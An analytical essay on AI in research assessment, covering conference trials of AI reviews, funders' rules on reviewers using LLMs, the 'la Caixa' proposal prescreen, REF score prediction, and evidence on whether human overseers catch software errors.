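ICLR ran a trial with a control group a year earlier, but its AI commented on the reviews rather than the papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) describes the system, which had five LLM steps built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two steps independently drafted comments on a review, and the others merged them, removed inaccurate or nitpicking ones, and formatted the rest. The system looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It was not given the reviewer's scores and did not suggest new criticisms.

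Before reviewing began, the researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would get comments. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, the system posted comments that only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see. The reviewer could revise the review or ignore the comments. In one case, a reviewer asked how a paper's method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

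The trial covered 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers, and 18,946 of the reviews received comments. About 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The gap slightly overstates the effect, because the 27% excludes 2,692 selected reviews that the system rated as already good enough, and those reviewers had less reason to revise.

Two AI researchers then compared 100 original reviews with their revised versions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. But all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, Zou and Thakkar's summary on ICLR's blog, gives the 89% without mentioning this. Most reviewers changed nothing, and being selected for comments lengthened the average review by only 14 words.

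The comments did not noticeably affect decisions. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. This is a good result for a system designed to improve explanations without influencing verdicts, though less encouraging for anyone who hoped better reviews would change decisions.

A larger intervention had similarly little effect on decisions. At ICML 2026, organisers randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to Policy A, the ban on LLMs, or the permissive Policy B. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) reports acceptance rates of 27.0% and 26.5% under the two policies, and average scores of 3.31 and 3.32. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 5.5% to 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly better.

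This experiment compared reviews under two policies, rather than reviews written with and without an LLM. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM, far more than ICML had caught with hidden phrases, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one forbidden use. The comparison would therefore somewhat understate any real effect of LLMs on scores. Average scores could also hide an effect if LLMs made some reviewers more generous and others harsher.

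### Whether an AI review adds a different view

An AI review is worth adding if it notices something the human reviewers miss. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that relying on AI reviewers would narrow the range of opinions.

Researchers compared the human reviews of 60 ICLR 2026 papers with new reviews written by AI agents. They converted each review into a list of numbers that represents its content and wording, then calculated how closely two lists point in the same direction. Identical reviews score 1. The average similarity between two reviews of the same paper was 0.811 for human reviews and 0.882 for AI reviews.

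Agreement on a single paper isn't necessarily bad, because two reviewers who both spot a missing control group will write similar things. Similarity between reviews of different papers is harder to defend, because authors learn very little from a question that fits nearly any paper. This similarity was 0.470 for human reviews, 0.553 for Claude's and 0.646 for GPT-5.1's. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common human phrases each appeared in fewer than 1%.

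The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, since Baumann and colleagues used only a couple of models with one fixed prompt, while real reviewers use different models and prompts. Among the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, the 21% that detection software classified as fully AI-generated had a slightly higher average similarity across papers than the rest (0.486 against 0.467). The measure also picks up style, so two AI reviews can score as similar even if they raise different objections.

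*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a later study with stronger models, avoids the problem of style by comparing the criticisms themselves. It collected 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, with the original human reviews, and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscripts. Forty-five scientists in the relevant fields then judged whether each of the 2,960 criticisms in these reviews was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence.

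Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same thing about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers and about 5% for a human and an AI. So one AI reviewer brings nearly as different a perspective as another person would, but a second AI reviewer adds much less. If three AI reviewers replaced the three human ones, they would comment on most of the same parts of the paper but make fewer than half of the specific criticisms.

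About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones no human reviewer had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. For GPT-5.2, 60% of criticisms met all three standards, compared with 48% for the human reviewer whom the scientists rated best on each paper. The top-rated human's criticisms were more often factually correct (92% against 86%), but GPT-5.2's correct criticisms were more often important.

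The best human reviewer still gave authors about twice as many fully useful points as GPT-5.2. In total, the scientists counted 544 criticisms from the top-rated humans that met all three standards, and 259 from GPT-5.2. However, the AI reviewers could raise at most five points per paper, while humans had no limit and included many small ones. A fairer test would ask the human reviewers for their best five. King and Worthington's finding that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts also compares individual reviews, so it does not show that a panel of AI reviewers would beat a panel of people.

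These results support AAAI's decision to add a single AI review. They also show a weakness in it, because the AI review adds a different opinion only if humans write the other reviews. Suppose one of a paper's two reviewers secretly has an LLM write the review. The chair then sees a labeled AI review, an unlabeled one, and a human review. If the two AI reviews make the same criticism, the chair will probably take the unlabeled one as independent confirmation from a human expert.

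### Do human scores predict acceptance better?

AAAI also left out scores, and Baumann and colleagues offer some evidence that this was wise. They took 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers with at least one human and one AI-generated review, and asked whether human or AI scores better predicted which papers ICLR accepted. They measured this with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

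The average human score put such a pair in the right order about 82 times in 100 (AUC 0.822), and the average AI score did so about 71 times (AUC 0.710).

The comparison favours the human scores because they helped cause the decisions they are used to predict. An area chair who sees scores of 8, 8 and 7 will usually accept the paper, so high scores naturally go with acceptance. The AI-generated scores also counted towards the decisions, since reviewers had submitted them as their own. But they had less weight because most reviews were human, and chairs may also have discounted reviews that looked AI-written. The human average also usually combined more scores, which made it less noisy.

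A fairer human benchmark uses people who had no influence on the decision. In 2021, NeurIPS sent some papers to two separate committees, which often disagreed. Using one committee's verdict to predict the other's gives an AUC of about 0.65, according to the figures in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026). This is lower than the 0.710 for AI scores at ICLR, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable either, because they come from different conferences and years, and the AI scores had some influence on the ICLR decisions. The NeurIPS figure also appears to use accept-or-reject verdicts, which contain less information than scores.

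*AiraXiv* (2026) describes a publishing platform for human and AI scientists. At a conference on the platform, AI scores separated the papers that humans accepted from those they rejected with an AUC of 0.78. If the people making those decisions could see the AI scores, the scores may have influenced the decisions, which is also a problem with the human figure at ICLR.

So the gap between 0.822 and 0.710 is weak evidence that people judge papers better than AI reviewers do. An AI reviewer would also score lower for correctly recognising a brilliant paper that the chairs rejected, because the scores measure how well it predicts acceptance.

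There are better reasons to distrust AI scores. In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, AI agents gave far higher scores than people did, averaging 7.3 for GPT and 6.1 for Claude against 4.3 for humans. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) reports that fully AI-generated reviews rated nearly every paper between 6 and 7, whatever its quality. Baumann and colleagues also found that purely cosmetic rewriting raised a paper's AI scores. They conclude that today's AI systems should not write reviews at all, but most of this evidence counts against the scores and against replacing several people with AI. It is a much weaker objection to one unscored review that people can check.

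### When a second opinion stays one

An AI review described as a second opinion can still decide whether a paper is accepted if a chair relies on it heavily enough. Whether that happens depends largely on whether the review includes a score, when people see it and who has to respond to it. Conferences have made different choices on the last two.

| Trial | What the AI assesses | Who sees it, and when | Who responds |
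|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | The reviewer's draft | The reviewer, an hour after submitting | The reviewer, if they wish |
| AAAI-26 | The paper | Chairs as soon as it exists; reviewers after submitting their own reviews | Authors, if they wish, but only if the paper survives the first phase |
| AAAI-27 | The paper | Reviewers after submitting their own reviews | The same as AAAI-26 |
| EMNLP 2026 | The paper | Authors, after the period for replying to reviews | Authors, in a survey about the AI review |

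EMNLP, a conference on language processing, keeps its AI reviews out of the decision, according to Baumann and colleagues. ECIS 2027, an information systems conference, also presents its AI review as feedback to help authors improve their papers, and its *FAQ* says authors can opt out. This kind of feedback is safe, but it can't help a chair notice a flaw that the human reviewers missed.

A chair can average a score into the others without reading the reasons behind it. Suppose two human reviewers give a paper 5 out of 10, the chair advances papers with an average above 5.5, and the AI gives 7. The average rises to 5.67 and the paper advances, although neither human reviewer wanted it to. If the AI gives almost every paper a 7, its score doesn't show that this paper is better than the others. If the AI's review has no score, the chair has to read it to get anything from it.

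Leaving out the score doesn't remove the AI review's influence, however. AAAI's AI reviews tended to dwell on minor issues, and a chair in a hurry may see a long list of weaknesses and conclude that the paper is bad. It would help if the system marked the weaknesses that matter to the decision, but it is worst at judging significance.

Someone who reads the AI review first may build their own opinion around it. The best direct evidence on this comes from a shopping experiment described in *First Impressions* (2026). An AI summary of product reviews moved people's ratings more when they read it before the individual reviews than after them. The order made no difference to the influence of the human reviews. Peer reviewers are experts with more time to think, so the effect on them may be smaller.

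AAAI-26 protected its reviewers from this. Under AAAI's instructions, they saw the AI review only after a paper was rejected in the first phase or, if it advanced, when its authors could reply. But the senior committee members, who recommended which papers to reject in the first phase, could see the AI review as soon as the system produced it, so they might have read it before any human review arrived. AAAI could have avoided this by withholding the AI review until the human reviews were in. For AAAI-27, AAAI again shows reviewers the AI review only after they have submitted their own, and says the AI review will play no formal role.

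Late access also has a drawback. Reviewers who have already committed to an opinion may be reluctant to change it, even when the AI has found a real error. That could partly explain why so few AAAI respondents changed their minds. ICLR's trial suggests that the drawback is tolerable, since more than a quarter of reviewers revised a finished review after seeing AI comments on it.

Nobody has to defend or withdraw a criticism made in an AI review. Suppose the AI review of a paper on training image classifiers says the comparison is unfair because the older methods got half as much training time. The authors could point out that an appendix repeats the test with equal time. A human reviewer who had made this mistake could concede the point, but an AI review can't. According to its *Overview of the AI Review System*, AAAI does not update the AI review after the authors reply. Human reviewers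 may still consider the reply during their discussion.

AAAI-26 rejected some papers in the first phase without giving authors a chance to respond, and the person recommending the rejection had read the AI review. If a false criticism in that review decided the recommendation, the authors would have learned of it only with the rejection, much as a visa applicant usually learns of an officer's doubts from the refusal. AAAI-27 has kept this arrangement.

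A chair who wants to reject a paper because of something only the AI noticed should first check the criticism, then state it as their own and let the authors reply before the decision. A person would then be responsible for the criticism and could admit to being wrong. This would take chairs more time, but only on papers where the AI review would otherwise decide the outcome. It would be better than requiring authors to answer every AI criticism. The reviews cost under a dollar each to produce, but a single objection may take an author hours to rebut, and many of the objections are minor. AAAI sensibly lets authors who reach the second phase choose which points to address.

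A conference could also measure how much its AI reviews influence decisions. AAAI could withhold them from a random tenth of papers in the first phase and see whether senior committee members reject a different share of those papers, or different kinds of papers. If they do, the AI reviews are influencing decisions, and the organisers would need to find out whether they improve them. The experiment would cost almost nothing and provide much better evidence than asking people whether the AI review changed their minds.

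## Grant proposals and national research assessment

Funders also ask researchers to judge one another's work, and use these judgements to distribute money, much of it public. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, awards more than £8 billion a year, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. Its budget is limited, so funding one team leaves less for others.

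Assessors have to compare proposals across a whole pool. According to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), at least three reviewers score each NIH application, and a panel generally discusses only the better-scoring half. Since a lapse in government funding in 2025, most panels have discussed only 30–35%, according to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). If some reviewers used an LLM that scored more generously than people do, the applications they scored would move up the ranking and push others out of the discussion.

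In the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), panels of academics grade the research of each participating university, and the results influence how the country distributes about £2 billion a year among universities, Research Information reports.

### What funders let their reviewers do

To protect confidentiality, NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) banned reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. Reviewers must sign an agreement to comply, though they may get an exception for accessibility tools if they tell the responsible official first.

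The ban still stands, and NIH (2026) repeated it in May along with its limit of six applications a year per principal investigator. NIH adopted the limit partly because of the growing number of AI-generated applications.

Other large funders have stricter or looser rules.

| Funder | Date of the rule | May an LLM read the proposal? | What may it do for the reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | June 2023, repeated May 2026 | No | Nothing, except as an agreed accessibility tool |
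| US National Science Foundation (NSF) | December 2023 | Only in a tool the NSF has approved | Handle public information; other uses not specified |
| European Research Council (ERC) | March 2026 | Only in a secure tool, and never to summarise or assess it | Polish or translate the review, search for background |
| UKRI | In force in July 2026 | No | Refine the language of the review |
| Australian Research Council (ARC) | April 2026 | Not in a public tool | Correct grammar, spelling, formatting and readability |

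NSF's *Notice to Research Community* (2023) mainly restricts where reviewers can send proposal text. It bans them from uploading proposals to tools the agency has not approved, and *NSF Restricts Use of AI in Grant Proposal Reviews* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the agency had approved none at the time. If NSF approved a secure tool, the notice would not clearly stop a reviewer from asking it for an opinion on a proposal.

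The European Research Council's (ERC) *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) sets out a principle of non-delegation that applies even if the model runs on the reviewer's own computer and shares nothing. Reviewers may not ask a model for a summary to avoid reading the full proposal, for a judgement of the proposal's novelty, or for a first draft to edit. They may ask a secure local tool to expand their own bullet points into paragraphs, though the ERC prefers to receive the bullet points themselves.

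The ERC also forbids reviewers to ask an AI tool whether a finished review is missing anything important, because it considers deciding what is important to be part of the judgement. British immigration judges are allowed to ask Copilot a very similar question about their draft rulings. The ERC's position seems too strict, because the tool's suggestions can do less harm once a reviewer has formed an opinion. Reviewers might paste in whatever the tool suggests, but they would already have read the proposal themselves.

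The rules for British and Australian assessors are closer to the ERC's than to the NSF's. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* limits assessors to using AI to refine their language and bars them from speculating about whether applicants used it. The ARC issued a policy against AI use in July 2023, after applicants complained about suspicious reports. One had noticed the words "regenerate response" at the bottom of some feedback, according to Research Professional News' *Use of generative artificial intelligence by grant assessors could "compromise integrity"*. ARC (2026) loosened the policy, and assessors may now use AI to help with the wording of a drafted assessment, but not to form an opinion.

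The ARC removes an assessment as soon as it suspects inappropriate use of AI, before any investigation. This protects applicants from AI-generated assessments, but if the suspicion is wrong, they lose an expert's assessment. Such suspicions are not rare. In September 2026 the appeals committee of the Croatian Science Foundation reported reasonable grounds to suspect that reviewers had used AI, according to srednja.hr's *'Packa' znanstvenicima koji ocjenjuju projekte*.

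Funders are much more relaxed about applicants using AI than about reviewers using it, and this puts pressure on the rules for reviewers. Four in five applicants to the UK innovation agency Innovate UK use generative AI to prepare their bids, according to the Innovation and Research Caucus' *Rebuilding the Assessment System*. Plausible bids have become much easier to write but not much easier to assess. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*, predict that reviewers could soon face so many good proposals that their choices will be largely arbitrary, though they say nobody can yet tell exactly how much of the growth in applications is due to AI.

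### The "la Caixa" Foundation's screen

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, uses software to help reject proposals before peer review. Its biomedical programme pays up to €1 million per project. In 2026 it funded 32 of 800 proposals, according to El Español's *80 proyectos dedicados a la biomedicina reciben 32,4 M* (2026). Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, who work for the foundation or its contractors, describe the system in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (2024).

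Three language models, far smaller than those behind chatbots, each sort every proposal into a bottom, middle or top class. The foundation trained them on the text of earlier proposals and their peer review scores. The system flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. Two people who have sat on the programme's selection committees then look at each flagged proposal, and if either has a reasonable doubt, it goes to peer review as usual. As with Canada's visa software, the models can let a proposal through but can't reject one.

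The foundation tested the system alongside its normal process in 2022 and began using it in 2023. The 2025 figures come from Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*.

| Round | Proposals | Flagged by all three models | Rescued by a person | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (test only) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

The human reviewers rescued between a quarter and nearly two-fifths of the flagged proposals, so they were clearly not accepting every flag. But the rescues have had little effect on who gets funded. None of the 30 proposals rescued in 2022 reached an interview in the real competition. One of the 35 rescued in 2023 did, but the foundation did not fund it.

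The 2022 test is the most useful evidence, because every proposal also went through ordinary peer review. Of the 86 that the screen would have removed, the foundation funded one. The programme's success rate was around 5%, so a random 86 would have included about four funded projects. The screen did better than chance, although one case is very little evidence.

That one case also shows the system's main weakness. Models trained on past scores are likely to mark down unusual proposals, and the foundation relies on its human reviewers to spot the good ones. This project was very different from those that usually succeed, and the peer reviewers were divided because some thought its impact too local, but both of the foundation's reviewers agreed with the models.

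The reviewers made the same mistake with an unflagged proposal. The organisers had mixed in 13 proposals that no model had flagged, and the reviewers would have discarded one that the foundation went on to fund. A quick reading may be a poor way to recognise a good project. But the reviewers also knew that most of the proposals in front of them were flagged, which may have influenced them, so the test can't separate the two explanations.

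Since 2023 nobody has reviewed the proposals the foundation removes, so it has had no way to see such mistakes. If the 2022 rate held, it would lose roughly one fundable project a year and spare its peer reviewers about a tenth of their proposals. It could check the rate with little extra work by sending ten randomly chosen flagged proposals a year through full review.

Some of the human reviewers worried that knowing a proposal was flagged would prejudice them, and discussed not being told. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues reply that the reviewers would then have to assess each proposal properly, which would defeat the purpose of the screen. Many reviewers also doubted that the savings were worth it and suggested a lottery among the proposals that passed. The foundation rejected the lottery, partly because about 30% of the proposals that reach peer review are still immature.

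Rejected applicants had no way to appeal when Carbonell Cortés and colleagues wrote. The group calls this its major concern because the human check is superficial and the reviewers have an incentive to agree with the models.

### Testing AI on past funding decisions

UKRI is being more cautious. It wants to halve grant processing time by 2031, and in September 2026 it announced that it would explore AI-assisted assessment, starting with a trial that compares AI's assessments of past applications with the decisions people made. It promises to keep human judgement central. One project with access to UKRI's past applications is testing AI in four roles: filtering out weak proposals, acting as a third reviewer, combining reviews, and scoring individual criteria such as originality (KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*).

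A retrospective trial can't harm applicants, and the AI can't have influenced the decisions it is compared with. But a high rate of agreement can be misleading. At the "la Caixa" Foundation in 2025, rejecting all 714 applications would have matched 95% of the final decisions. A useful trial would report how many funded projects the AI would have rejected.

Even then, the trial would measure agreement with the panels, not whether either side was right. Funders rarely find out what a rejected project would have achieved, much as visa offices never learn whether a refused applicant would have gone home.

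### Predicting scores for the Research Excellence Framework

The REF looks like a better candidate for automation because it assesses existing research and doesn't publish grades for single papers. Panels grade papers from one star to four, but publish only the share of each department's work that earns each grade. The REF is also expensive. The 2021 exercise cost an estimated £471 million, or about £3 million for each of the 157 participating institutions, according to Briefly's *AI could transform research assessment*.

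Mike Thelwall, Kayvan Kousha and colleagues tried to predict the panels' grades in *Predicting article quality scores with machine learning* (2023). They used provisional scores for 84,966 articles submitted to REF 2021 and grouped the scores into three levels. In each subject they trained software on half the articles, using about 1,000 inputs drawn largely from citation and publication records, and tested it on the rest.

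In the subject where the software did best, it gave 72% of articles the same score as the panel. Always guessing the most common score would have matched the panel about half the time. The predictions worked best in medicine, the physical sciences and economics. They were much less useful in the other social sciences, mathematics, engineering, the arts and the humanities, where they were sometimes hardly better than guessing.

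The software was not accurate enough to replace the panels. Even in the best subject, it gave more than one article in four the wrong score. Thelwall and colleagues improved accuracy by keeping only the predictions the software was most confident about, but people would still have had to read most of the articles. Relying on citation records would also have given universities a reason to chase citations.

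LLMs can judge an article from its text, without waiting for citations. In *Can ChatGPT evaluate research quality?* (2024), Thelwall had GPT-4 grade 51 of his own articles 15 times each and compared the results with his own grades. The correlation (1 is perfect agreement in ranking, 0 is none) averaged 0.28 for a single run and rose to 0.51 when he averaged the grades from all 15 runs.

Thelwall and Abdallah Yaghi then tried a smaller model on up to 200 articles in each of the REF's 34 subjects, in *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (2024). The panels' scores for individual articles are not public, so they compared the model's score for each article with its department's average. The correlation was highest in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience (0.78), close to zero in philosophy (0.08), and slightly negative in clinical medicine. A high correlation therefore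 shows that the model can tell strong departments from weak ones, which is much easier than grading a paper. The model saw only titles and abstracts, and its training data may have included the published REF results. Both studies used models that are now old, so current ones may do better.

### Right for the university, wrong for the paper

Software can get a department's overall results exactly right while misjudging many of its papers. For example, if a department submits 100 papers and the software agrees with the panel on 72 of them, its errors on the other 28 can cancel out.

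| Panel's grade | Software: two stars | Software: three stars | Software: four stars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stars | 14 | 6 | 0 | 20 |
| Three stars | 6 | 36 | 8 | 50 |
| Four stars | 0 | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 20 | 50 | 30 | 100 |

The bottom row matches the last column, so the department gets the same result from the software as from the panel, with an average of 3.1 stars. But the software overrated 14 papers and underrated another 14, including 8 of the 30 best.

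The errors won't usually cancel this neatly. If each error is independent and equally likely to go up or down, the department's average will typically be off by about 0.05 of a star. The average for a department with only 10 papers will typically be off by about 0.17, so small departments would bear more of the risk. A single paper's error isn't averaged out.

Errors that mostly go in one direction don't cancel out, however many papers there are. If the software underrated 24 papers and overrated 4, it would still be right 72% of the time, but the average would fall to 2.9. This could happen to a department that does unusual work, for the same reason that the "la Caixa" models flagged an unusual project. Similarly, averaging 15 runs of an LLM reduces the random variation between runs but leaves any bias they share.

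A level of accuracy that would be acceptable for dividing money among universities may be unacceptable for a grant, a conference paper or a visa, where each decision affects one applicant. A fair test for the REF would check whether the software consistently underrates particular departments or subjects.

### REF 2029

Rebecca Fairbairn, the REF's director, said in UKRI's *Use of generative AI in application preparation and assessment* that the REF would develop its own policy on generative AI with its panels. The final guidance for REF 2029 was due in October 2026, according to the University of Liverpool's *Assessment, REF and KEF preparation*.

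Universities grade their own staff's papers to decide which to submit for assessment. Some already use generative AI for this, according to Times Higher Education's *Most academics strongly opposed to using AI in REF 2029* (2025), which reports on a study led by the University of Bristol. The software is least reliable when rating single papers, as it does here, and a department may leave out an academic's best paper if the software underrates it.

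Liverpool allows AI for drafting and for modelling possible submissions, but people make every decision about quality and selection. LSE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in REF Preparations* allows AI for early tasks such as finding eligible papers and drafting descriptions of research impact.

The Bristol study found that the vast majority of academics oppose using AI to assess REF 2029, though senior staff were generally more favourable. HEPI's *Pause for REFlection* reports that research leaders and REF staff consulted at 17 universities broadly expect the exercise to rely more on AI, and perhaps to need full automation to survive. Senior staff have to find the £3 million, which may explain some of the difference.

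## Whether human overseers catch the machine's errors

Visa officers, area chairs and grant panels are supposed to notice when software is wrong. Researchers have mostly tested other people in similar positions, such as judges, police officers, bankers, caseworkers and law students. The people tested tend to miss some of the software's errors and overturn some of its correct answers, so a human check improves decisions only if it corrects more mistakes than it introduces.

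### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, a visa officer might refuse an applicant because the software marked a bank statement as forged, even though the bank has confirmed the balance. An error of omission is failing to act because the software gave no warning. A programme chair might accept a paper with an invented reference because the reference checker didn't flag it.

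Earlier research gives little reason to think overseers avoid these errors. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen, including Canada's directive on automated decisions, emphasise that an official keeps discretion, and seven ask for meaningful human involvement. Green then reviewed studies of how people use algorithms and concluded that the vast majority suggest people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies expect.

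London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges made the opposite error, often overriding software that recommended releasing defendants before trial. They were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

Green's evidence predates today's LLMs. It also includes an exception, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that the judges in one study followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. They did not follow it blindly, but the figure doesn't show whether they overrode it in the right cases.

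People may also accept advice that fits what they already believe and doubt advice that doesn't, which researchers call selective adherence. An officer who expects young single men to overstay will readily accept a high risk score for one of them, but may look for a reason to dismiss a low one. *'Just like I thought'*, an earlier experiment with a mock predictive policing system, found this pattern among Dutch police officers, who followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Such officers can catch the software's errors when their intuition is good, but they will also resist correct advice when their intuition is wrong.

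### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment to test whether overseers would stop software from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, and the Commission publicised the experiment in January 2025.

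The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers, as a stand-in for work, and play a game in which they could repay a lender who had trusted them with money. They used the results to train software that recommended which applicants to hire or lend to. One version used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The "fair" version ignored both characteristics.

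1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between 12 pairs of applicants. About a third worked alone, a third used the fair version of the software and a third used the discriminatory version. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as readily as the group with the fair version did. Participants working alone favoured women, while those with the discriminatory version favoured men. The fair version removed the gender bias but not the bias by nationality.

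Even when the software clearly rated one applicant higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following the software throughout. But even a weak influence can cause discrimination if it always pushes in the same direction, so a low rate of agreement with software doesn't prove that overseers are catching its errors.

The warning's failure matters for the EU's AI Act because Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. The participants in this experiment knew what was wrong with their software, but it still influenced them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of the Act's explicit mention of this bias.

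The evidence on selective adherence is mixed. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants followed the discriminatory version of the software more often when it agreed with their own preferences. But those preferences affected choices about as much with software as without it, so the software doesn't seem to have amplified them.

In earlier Dutch experiments, people judged teachers with the help of a prediction that other evidence contradicted. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, which counts against automation bias. They were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This pattern did not appear in a later round with civil servants, perhaps because a scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits had recently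 made officials more careful.

None of these experiments tested visa officers, but there is reason to expect selective adherence among them. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), a paper on LLMs in immigration decisions, cites research showing that stereotypes about nationality, race and religion affect how immigration officers treat people.

### Evidence from generative AI

An LLM can give reasons and point to evidence, which could make its errors easier to catch or its wrong answers more persuasive. The broadest evidence comes from two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. The earlier one, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), analysed more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary) worse than the better of the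 two alone. Combining them helped where people were better than the AI and hurt where the AI was better. Wilson and colleagues point out that the losses came in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. These averages mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, so they can't predict what would happen in a particular visa office. But AI can help officers decide better than they would alone, even if the officers make the AI's decisions worse.

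Nava, which built a chatbot to explain the rules of American benefit programmes, describes a randomised trial in which 125 caseworkers answered hypothetical client questions, some with the help of AI-generated answers. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot improved accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains on the hardest questions. This doesn't show that caseworkers caught the chatbot's errors, because copying every answer from a mostly accurate chatbot would also improve their accuracy.

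A study of court work comes closer to testing oversight. American courts review huge numbers of default judgments, in which a creditor wins because the debtor never responds. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment.

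Researchers asked 66 law students to review 12 cases each against seven legal requirements. Half the reviews came from students with an LLM-based assistant, which judged whether the file met each requirement and linked its answer to highlighted passages in the documents. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without it and 25.9% faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a case that unaided students got right.

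Averaged over the seven requirements, the students alone were right about 88% of the time, the assistant alone about 93%, and the two together about 94%. The gain from adding the human check to the assistant was not statistically significant. The students had ten minutes per case, while the court's staff have about four. Most of the requirements were facts that a reader could confirm in the file, such as the date of a last payment. Some visa work is like this, but an officer can't look up whether an applicant will return home.

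### When review reduces errors

Whether a human check helps depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that reviewers catch and correct, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. Reviewers remove *d* × *e* errors per case and add *f* × (1 − *e*), so review reduces errors only if

*d* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

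Suppose software decides 10,000 cases with an error rate of 5%, and reviewers catch 40% of the errors and wrongly overturn 3% of the correct outputs. The software makes 500 errors, and the reviewers fix 200 of them. But they also overturn 285 of the 9,500 correct outputs, which leaves 585 errors. The reviewers make the results worse, although they are more than ten times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. To improve the results at this error rate, they would have to be more than 19 times as likely, because there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one.

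The same reviewers would be useful with a less accurate machine.

| Machine's error rate | Errors before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 357 |
| 5% | 500 | 585 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 870 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,440 |

These reviewers have no net effect on accuracy when the machine is wrong about 7% of the time. As the software improves, they have to get better at telling its errors from its correct answers to be useful. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 finding that people reduced performance where the AI was stronger.

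The error rate for visas is hard to estimate, but AI still makes many mistakes on some government work. The best model on Vals AI's leaderboard for questions about SNAP, the American food stamp programme, answers 76.93% correctly. If software decided cases with that error rate, the reviewers in the example would cut the number of errors by 30%.

The court study supports the 3% rate of wrongly overturned outputs, though that rate may look pessimistic. The assistant was wrong about 7% of the time, and the students' review reduced its error rate by only about one percentage point. If the students caught 60% of its errors, they must also have overturned roughly 3.6% of its correct answers.

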